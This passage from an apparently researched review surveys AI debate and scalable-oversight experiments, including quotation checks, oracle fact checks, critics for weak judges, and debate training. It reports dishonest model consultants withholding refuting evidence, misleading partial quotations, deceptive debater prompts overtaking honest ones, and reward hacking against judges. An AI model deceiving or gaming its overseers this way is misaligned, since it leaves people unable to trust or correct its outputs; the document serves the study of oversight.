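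A larger study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), soon found a clear advantage with model debaters too. Its debates had three rounds and a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript. For the strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge.

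| Judge | No debaters | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, except the last figure, which comes from earlier readers of QuALITY. The people judging debates came close to that figure. They were also better calibrated in debate than in consultancy and tended to be underconfident, whereas the model judges were overconfident. Discarding all human verdicts below 75% confidence would have left 65% of the questions, with 94% accuracy.

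Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' skill. They built 20 debaters from four models and ranked them in a tournament by how often the judge sided with them, without using the correct answers. The judge was more accurate when two copies of a higher-ranked debater debated each other, because extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. In consultancy, the judge was less accurate with higher-ranked debaters.

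Michael has doubts about the second trend because the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), therefore used a better-calibrated judge.

All these gains depend on the judge having less information than the debaters. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate and judge ordinary test questions, with no hidden text, debate helped on only one of ten tests. GPT-4 debaters also didn't help when the judge was Claude 2, a weaker model. Carro and colleagues cite a related warning by Kenton and colleagues (2024) that verified quotes and the debaters' exclusive access to the text limit how far such experiments can test the theory. Much of the gain in hidden-text tasks may come simply from the debaters passing on information from the text to a judge who can't read it.

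Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, extend it to several languages and to tasks with images. Their two experts argue only for the answers they would give on their own. Debate consistently beats a single expert across six tasks.

### How often the deciding passage stayed hidden

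In both main studies, the researchers read the transcript of every debate or consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes of the mistake. They report each cause as a share of the mistakes, which makes the formats hard to compare because consultancy produced more mistakes. The table converts their figures into shares of all verdicts. One mistake can have several causes, so the rows don't add up to the total.

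| | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong verdicts | 26% | 16% | 22% | 12% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 14% | – | 16% | – |
| Honest side used its evidence badly | 5% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 5% | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The second and third rows can't overlap, because one concerns dishonest consultants and the other honest ones. Together they show that problems with the choice of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 19% of consultancies in both studies, and in 7% or 8% of debates. The figures are close even though one study used people and the other used models. However, the counts in the human study are small, at 18 consultancies and 11 debates.

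Adding an opponent therefore more than halved the problem. The problem that remained in debate was mostly that the honest debater had the passage but didn't use it. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest debater had never quoted a sentence in the story that would have settled the question or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Sometimes it repeated a quotation it had already used instead.

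A more skilled honest debater should make fewer mistakes of this kind, though a more skilled liar would also be harder to refute. Skill may help less when the evidence is long. In Khan and colleagues' study, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, and it required large inferences beyond the text in 14%.

Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debate from 88% to as much as 98% by pooling six human judgements on the same question and weighting each by the judge's confidence. They couldn't tell whether pooling mainly compensated for mistakes by the judges or by the honest debaters.

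### What a verified quotation proves

A lying debater can invent anything in these debates except a verified quotation. In Khan and colleagues' system, a debater marks a quotation, and a program searches the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels the quotation verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. Judges have instructions to trust only verified quotations, though model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

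Without such a check, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, the model judge's accuracy dropped in both debate and consultancy. It rose well above its usual level when they kept the quotations and removed the arguments instead. The arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. This fits the first study by Parrish and colleagues, in which snippets helped people but arguments didn't. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because judging a bare list of quotations is an unnatural task for people.

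But the program checks only that the quoted words occur in the story, so a writer can use a real quotation to defend a wrong answer. One question in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's plea that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

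The quotation is genuine, and a judge who saw nothing else might find the argument reasonable. The reply quotes another passage, in which the ship explains that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that, so the judge has to infer it from the other side's failure to quote any mention of them.

Quoting only part of a sentence can do more damage than leaving out a distant passage. Suppose the supplier in the ministry's case writes, "Please disregard our earlier price of 0.9 million for the warehouse." The proposer could quote "price of 0.9 million for the warehouse" and pass the check. A check that ignores punctuation might even accept "90 million" as a quotation of "9.0 million", an error that matters much more in a budget than in science fiction.

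An opponent with the same letter can repair this cut with three words. A false impression built from a dozen genuine quotations is much harder to correct, because each quotation may need its own context and the opponent can quote no more than the liar. With 250 characters of quotation per turn, or about forty words, a debater has to choose which distortions to answer.

Software could help by showing the sentences on either side of each quotation. Michael and colleagues' interface did less, listing all the quotations in the order they appear in the story so the judge could see how they fitted together. With either measure, the judge still cannot see a passage that nobody quotes. The dishonest consultants in Khan and colleagues' study exploited this by quoting passages that seemed to support their answer and avoiding the ones that would have refuted it.

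### Asking questions and adding rounds

A judge who suspects evidence is missing can ask for it. Michael and colleagues describe consultancies in which careful questioning brought out the right evidence. More often it failed, and the judge then had to guess whether the consultant was hiding a passage or no such passage existed. If a dishonest consultant can evade most questions, the judge learns very little from an unsuccessful search.

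In debate, questions seem to matter less. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round or only read the finished transcript. This surprised them, because questions let a judge direct the debate towards whatever is still unclear. One possible explanation is that the opponent already asks most of the useful questions. For model judges, accuracy even fell when a model questioned the debaters.

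Extra rounds don't reliably help either. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed high but didn't improve, and the accuracy of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after the second round. The best results came after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. More rounds did help in consultancy, perhaps because a judge that keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant.

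The human debates suggest the opposite. Michael and colleagues blame 33% of the mistakes in debate on judges who stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. They suggest requiring one more round in both cases, which is sensible, but the evidence is weak because they don't report how many correct verdicts also came after one round. If quick verdicts were equally common among those, stopping early wouldn't explain much about the mistakes.

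These results are compatible if an extra round helps only when a debater quotes a new passage. Human debaters almost always had something new to quote, whereas the GPT-4 debaters in the same study often repeated themselves. When debaters repeat themselves, an extra round gives a weak judge no new evidence, only more argument that could confuse it.

### A few fact checks can be worse than none

Judges could also check the debaters' claims against the text without reading it. An online post from April 2026 describes a test of this with three invented worlds, each described in about a page full of details about politics and history. A language model wrote the descriptions and 106 questions whose answers required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates of three rounds each.

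The judge saw the debate but not the description of the world. It could ask a limited number of questions to an "oracle", another copy of the model that had the description. Each question could only be whether the description supported a debater's claim, and the oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | Larger judge (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
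|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | – |

Asking the oracle two questions raised the larger judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 30. The author read the debates that the judge got right without the oracle and wrong with it, and found two main causes of these errors.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began when the oracle rejected a true or nearly true claim from the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a certain party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text stated that the party had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", and the honest debater lost credibility.

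About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had the opposite cause. The judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater to check, got confirmation that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better case. In the ministry's budget dispute, the equivalent mistake would be to confirm that the invoice for 0.9 million is genuine and therefore ignore the letter that corrects it.

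The author thinks the first cause may be a flaw in the experiment that a better oracle could fix. The second cause was less common in the larger judge, but the author doubts that greater ability would eliminate it. People also misread fact checks and trust speakers who say true but irrelevant things, the author notes.

Both causes concern what the judge checked. In Irving and colleagues' original design, a single check decides the debate because the debaters have already narrowed their dispute to one fact. The debaters in this test made long speeches with a dozen claims each, so confirming or rejecting one claim did almost nothing to decide the debate, but the judge gave it too much weight. The judge also couldn't check a fact that neither debater had mentioned.

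The rise for the smaller judge from no questions to one could be chance. The test with 20 questions covered only 39 debates, so a true error rate of up to about 7% could still have produced no errors. The post also has no condition in which the judge answers without a debate, so the 1.9% may be partly because the wrong answers were easy to spot.

### Searching for evidence during the debate

The debaters in all these tests start with all the evidence, but those in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) have to look for evidence as they debate. One model argues for a claim about COVID-19 and another argues against it. Before the debate, the system collects relevant abstracts from medical papers. In each round, both sides say what evidence is still missing and search for it. Three judges, each a different model, read the entire record and vote.

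With this continuing search, the majority verdict was correct on 81.7% of 120 claims. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.2% and the amount of evidence per claim fell by nearly half, but the judges agreed with each other more often. Their agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Chowdhury and colleagues call this an epistemic bubble, in which judges with the same incomplete evidence reach the same wrong conclusion. Three officials who had all read the ministry's report but not the supplier's letter would agree in the same way. Their system's confidence score depends mostly on how many judges voted for the winning side, because agreement was the best predictor of accuracy in their tuning data. But removing the new evidence made the judges agree more and be right less often, so a score based on agreement could rise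 as the verdicts get worse.

The fall in accuracy is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to nine claims out of 120 and the full system's accuracy ranged from 79% to 95% across three runs. The version without the search was also limited to three rounds per debate, while the full system could stop early or continue for up to ten. GPT-5-mini, working alone with about 19 pieces of evidence collected in advance, was right on 85.8% of the claims, more than the full system. The experiment provides some evidence that searching during a debate helps, but it doesn't show that the debate itself improved accuracy.

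### A better judge with nothing to read

A stronger judge might notice from the answer alone that something is missing. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this without debaters in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave three models 1,100 claims, with and without the document each claim should agree with. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much to run as the cheapest.

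Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims that a judge flags and the share of true claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. They point out that three models can't establish a limit for all future ones. A model may also know some facts from its training, but even a more skilled judge can't recover a fact that is in neither the answer nor its memory.

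One of their examples is a pure omission. Somebody wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to build an extra storey, and an AI system replied that the passages it had found didn't make this clear. A judge that saw only this reply checked it three times and found nothing wrong. The reply was careful and fluent, and admitting ignorance is often the right thing to do. But one of the passages gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot, and the judge objected when it could read them.

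Feedback from a judge that lacks the relevant material can also make work worse. In another experiment, a system revised its work in response to complaints from a judge that couldn't see the instructions the work had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the system received only a request to revise, the share rose to 87%.

Giving the judge a text helps only if it is the right text. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source that belonged to a different question, it made 20.9 false accusations per correct answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source and 7.5 when it had the right one. When the judge was checking a news summary against the original article, even giving it a correct reference summary lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because it objected to true sentences that the reference summary left out. A reference answer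 did help on questions with only one correct answer.

The text a judge needs can be short, however. In a test on 166 answers, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11% of the source, and a judge that saw only those sentences found 98% as many errors as one that saw the whole source, with slightly more false alarms. This is encouraging for debates with tight quotation limits, but an automatic search picked the sentences in this test, while in a debate they are picked by two sides that each want to win. If the supplier's letter were in the ministry's own files, a search for sentences about the warehouse would probably find it, whichever side it hurt. The official could run that search before the debate and wouldn't have to rely on either debater to mention the letter.

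## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole answer but may miss the flaw

Suppose the official in the ministry's case has the whole report, every invoice and the supplier's letter, but only an afternoon to read them. She may miss the line that says 0.9 million. Similarly, a programmer can read every line of an AI-written program without noticing that one is wrong. These judges already have all the text, so a critic has to show them where to look, and they have to understand what they find there.

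### The same debates with and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations directly. They ran debates at Google DeepMind on nine collections of questions, with 128 questions from each. In three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which included school mathematics, logic exercises and very hard science questions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The ninth used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. (All four are weak by present standards.)

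Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also had each judge answer without help. When the article was hidden from the judges, debate beat this baseline for every judge except the weakest, though all the judges did best when they could read the article.

With no hidden text, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
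|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Debate helps a little or not at all in those rows. Carro and colleagues say their results are consistent with this.

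The transcripts suggest that the judge often went wrong because it failed to use correct criticism from the honest debater. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic exercises in which the strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

Better debaters don't help judges much in catching a flaw when the whole answer is visible. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with stronger debaters on the hidden-text tasks, but they found no clear trend on the other tasks. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, from August 2024, also reports that the link between persuasive debaters and accurate judges, seen when debaters have more information than the judge, didn't carry over to cases where they have better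 reasoning ability instead.

### When the AI chooses its side

A developer would normally let a system give its own answer. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by selecting the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. They call the version with one speaker open consultancy. In open debate, a second debater must argue for the other answer.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the model chose the correct answer 84% of the time. In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. In open debate, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much better when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats for the strongest judge and lower in debate for the weaker ones.

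A critic can be useful without raising the judge's accuracy. Suppose a system answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, so a judge who always agrees with it is 84% accurate. If a critic helps the judge catch 8 of the 16 wrong answers but also persuades it to reject 8 of the 84 right ones, accuracy is still 84%, but the judge approves half as many wrong answers. This matters if the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the system to repeat it.

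The rules of this design require the second debater to object even when the answer is correct, which may cause some of the harm to correct answers.

### A critic that is allowed to agree

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako still described debate's advantage as disappearing when the judge has full access to the context. In May, they and Goyal published *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found exceptions.

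In this version, the proposer produces a solution and the critic decides whether to agree with it, and both can win. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline is the same without the critic, so no model has to defend an answer it believes is false.

One set of tasks is 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The other is ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one, getting every cell right. In each of the five pairs of models, the debater solves more of the tasks alone than the judge does. The gap is largest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solves 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solves 12.5%.

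The researchers don't use plain accuracy as their main measure because most solutions are correct. On the puzzles, a judge who approved everything from Claude Opus 4.6 would be about 61% accurate without ever catching an error. They use macro-F1 instead. For wrong solutions, it combines the share that the judge rejects (recall, R) with the share of the judge's rejections that are justified (precision, P) as

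F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The judge that approves everything gets 0.76 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.38.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added olympiad-style mathematics in June. This table gives the judge's macro-F1 for all eight combinations:

| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
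|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | maths | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
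| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | maths | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | maths | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate beats consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the puzzles and with the larger Qwen pair on code, and all three gains are statistically significant. The other two code pairs show no benefit. Their samples rule out gains of more than about three to five points, but not smaller ones.

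Most of the improvement comes from rejecting more wrong answers. Out of every 1,000 programs written by the larger Qwen model, about 264 were wrong. The judge approved 160 of these after consultancy and 87 after debate. It rejected about 35 correct programs in both cases.

In mathematics, comparing debate only with consultancy makes debate look more helpful than it was. The gpt-oss judge did better after a debate than after a consultancy, but it did just as well when it saw only the answer. The proposer's defence had made this judge worse, and debate only undid that harm. The smallest judge did better with the answer alone than with a full debate.

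### Two objections to the measure and the game

A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who gives both verdicts often, even if the judge is guessing. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so debate could score better without helping them tell right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. Judges who guessed at random, but approved as often as the real ones, would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 they measured. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't reward guessing, was 14.3 points higher in debate. Together, these results answer the objection well. Plain accuracy was also higher in debate, by 7.6 points on code and about 11 on the puzzles.

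The commenter also objected that this isn't really an adversarial debate, only a grader with some extra structure. Elasky and colleagues accept that description, and their instructions to the models describe the task as a collaborative review. A critic rewarded for winning might object to everything, and a proposer rewarded for winning might hide its mistakes better, so we can infer little from the results about how the game would go under that pressure.

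Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on the judge's instructions and strength. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a failing input. When the researchers removed this advice, the larger Qwen judge improved in consultancy, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original instructions but a judge as strong as the debaters, the lead was 3.3 points. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, so the critic seems to have been making up for a weak judge.

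Giving a judge a second adviser is not as useful as giving it a critic. When the Qwen judges on code heard from two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger judge didn't improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

### A critic worth listening to, and a judge who checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarise.

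In every pair, the critic was better at checking than at solving. Models that solved 60–74% of the tasks were right 76–91% of the time when they checked a solution. But this isn't enough for a pair to benefit. In the two pairs that didn't, the judge was already about as good a checker as the critic. The gpt-oss judge approved about 40% of wrong programs when it saw only the program, while its critic endorsed 53% of them.

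To measure the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. Judges in the three pairs that benefited had done so in 78–100% of the sampled verdicts, whichever format they used. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

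In one programming problem, the task is to produce a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. (A node's subtree is the node and everything below it.) The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejects s only if s is less than n. With three nodes, the program therefore accepts sums of 3 and 4, although the minimum is 5. Working alone, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found nothing wrong, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again, tried an input that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

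In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic pointed out that the program gives the wrong answer when the input is 0. The program prints 4, and the correct answer is 1. (The critic mistakenly said that it prints 0, but this didn't affect the objection.) The judge had the decisive evidence but wrote a table in which the program handles this input with a special rule and prints 1. The program contains no such rule. The judge approved the program with a confidence of 0.99.

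A judge who checks an answer may still check the wrong thing. In at least 89% of the wrong puzzle answers that judges approved, they had accepted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the grid followed it, when they needed to test the rule itself. One consultant claimed that the solution was four mirrored copies of the input. This rule didn't fit one of the example grids, but the judge didn't test it on that grid. It compared rows that the consultant had already marked as matching, and approved a grid with 165 wrong cells.

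Telling a judge to check harder can also make it less accurate. In one debate, a proposer and a critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the larger Qwen judge overruled them because of a bug it had invented, in a line that runs only when the supposed problem can't occur. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering made them less accurate or had no significant effect. They suspect that weaker judges disregard good arguments in favour of their own poorer reasoning. Checking probably helps only judges who can do it reliably.

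The evidence for the two conditions is still limited. Both held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The figures on checking cover only correct verdicts, and no person has confirmed the reviewing model's labels.

In the June post, the larger Qwen judge's recall on code was 0.88 when its critic was right and 0.47 when its critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the time the judges were probably accepting what their critics said without checking it, though they had been told to check. Some of the drop in recall is expected, because critics are more often wrong on harder problems. The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same flaws. But a judge that really checked should have depended less on its critic than this.

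*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that developers take a small sample of tasks with known answers, measure how well the critic and the judge each classify them, and use debate only if the critic is clearly better. Developers can follow this advice without settling the question.

### One critique, without the debate

Nearly all the benefit in these experiments came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited in the May experiments, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. For the smallest Qwen judge on code, the rebuttals changed 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections but produced no measurable gain. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

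On the puzzles, judging an existing answer cost about 13 cents with one critique from Gemini and 49 cents with a full debate. The researchers suggest a simpler procedure in which one model answers, an independent critic checks the answer once, and the judge sees the answer and the critique.

In theory, rebuttals help by narrowing the dispute. These critics could usually name the suspicious line or input straight away, so there was little left to narrow. Rebuttals may also matter more when a critic has a reason to make false accusations. One critic left out a step when simulating a correct program and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty simulation. A judge who saw only the critique would not have seen the proposer's correction.

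In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have two models answer expert-level questions and then use later turns to look for the exact point on which they disagree. Either model may adopt the other's answer. Weak judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate, which is about what they would get by guessing between a right and a wrong answer.

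The procedure helps a weak judge mainly by leaving it fewer disputes to settle. It assumes that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. If both models adopt the same wrong answer, Jiang and colleagues expect the judge to accept it nearly every time. Irving and colleagues chose a zero-sum reward to prevent this kind of agreement, but the procedure has no such protection.

### How often critics miss the flaw

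The May experiments let us estimate q, the chance that a critic finds a flaw and shows it. The table is calculated from the published counts of how often each critic agreed and disagreed.

| Critic | Task | Objected to wrong answers | Objected to right answers | Wrong answers among those it endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 78% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 49% | 3% | 26% |
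| Qwen3.5-122B | code | 73% | 5% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | code | 47% | 4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | code | 63% | 16% | 19% |

So q was at most about 0.5 to 0.8, since a critic can also object to a wrong answer for a bad reason. After any of these critics endorses an answer, the judge should still be far from certain that the answer is correct. The Opus critic missed half of the wrong answers but was still useful, partly because its judge had been rejecting many correct answers.

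False objections were more common on code than on puzzles. The researchers think this is because a faulty simulation of a program looks plausible to a judge who can't run the program, whereas a judge can quickly expose an invented puzzle rule by checking it against several example grids.

None of these experiments varies how rare the flaw is. Kenton and colleagues vary the task, the judge and the format, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't examine whether the length of the question or answer affects which verdicts change. The critics could read the entire answer before they spoke, so the flaws were harder to recognise than to reach. The flaws' effects weren't necessarily rare either, since the faulty tree program failed six of its ten tests.

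Hidden tests are also poor at finding the rarest flaws. If a program goes wrong only on an input that no test includes, the experiment counts it as correct, and a critic who finds the flaw appears to have made a false accusation. Tests can reject reasonable programs too. The researchers had earlier used a popular collection of 1,140 programming tasks and found problems with the instructions or tests in 646 of them. One test required a list of 9 dates when the natural reading of the instructions gave 10, so a judge who approved a reasonable program was marked wrong.

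Mathematics has a similar problem, because the score depends only on the final answer. In one debate, the critic accepted a crucial step without checking it, but the debate still counted as a success because the final number happened to be right.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by planting the flaws themselves, so that they know where the flaws are. In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single judge at spotting flaws planted in research code.

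The ministry's critic, with a q of about 0.01, is in a much worse position than any critic in the table, and the official would need to know that. The judges in these experiments tended to follow their critics even when the critics were wrong. Nobody has tested whether judges would trust a critic less after learning how little of the answer it had checked.

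## Training models on debate verdicts

When the ministry official approves a false report, the ministry overspends on one vaccination programme. If a developer uses her verdicts as rewards in training, the mistake also makes the system slightly more likely to write that kind of report again. Over thousands of debates, the system learns to write whatever reliably wins her approval, whether or not it is true.

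Random mistakes by a judge do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose a judge approves 90% of sound reports and, at random, 10% of flawed ones. Sound reports still earn nine times as much reward, so the system learns to write them. Now suppose she instead approves every report that mentions an external audit, and 1% of reports do so before training. The mistake hardly matters at first, but if each round of training doubles the odds that a report mentions an audit, 91% of reports will do so after ten rounds. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns more reward without getting better at the task. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones, such as a judge's tendency to favor claims that play on human biases or emotions.

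The researchers who worked with images tried to correct such weaknesses by training the judge. Most studies with language models keep the judge fixed and train only the debaters.

### Self-play on hidden texts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was an early success in 2024. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued from both. The judge's confidence at the end showed which version had done better, and training made the model more likely to write that one. The debaters' training didn't use the correct answers. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on earlier verdicts by people, partly because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant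 72% of the time.

The model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before self-play and 67% afterwards. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The researchers also trained a consultant. It convinced the judge 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but the judge became no more accurate.

They then tested how much of debate's advantage came from the exchange between the debaters:

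| What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides. The debaters' replies to each other added at most two, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts.

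Having an opponent during training seems to have mattered more. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, though this change was barely significant, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. When a different model judged the speeches, the debaters that had done well with the original judge did well again (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, so the trained consultant had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

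*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* describes a cheaper experiment that improves the debaters' instructions and leaves the models unchanged. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest. Ratings correlated positively with judge accuracy, at 0.89 in one run. But that run included a group of instructions the researchers deliberately kept bad, which probably raised the correlation. In another run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two.

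### Mathematics with a fixed judge

The hidden story gave those debaters an advantage that a system doing mathematics wouldn't have. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on competition mathematics, where the judge could read everything. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The debaters started training slightly below that level but soon passed it.

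The researchers compared three protocols:

- **A:** The proposer writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- **AB:** A critic first attacks the solution, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
- **ABA:** The proposer also replies to the critic before the judge decides.

One model played both the proposer and the critic, and learned from both roles. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had reference answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

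They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, and FP is the number of wrong answers it approves. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects.

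In this invented example, the proposer answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Judge accuracy | 86% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.66 | 0.33 |

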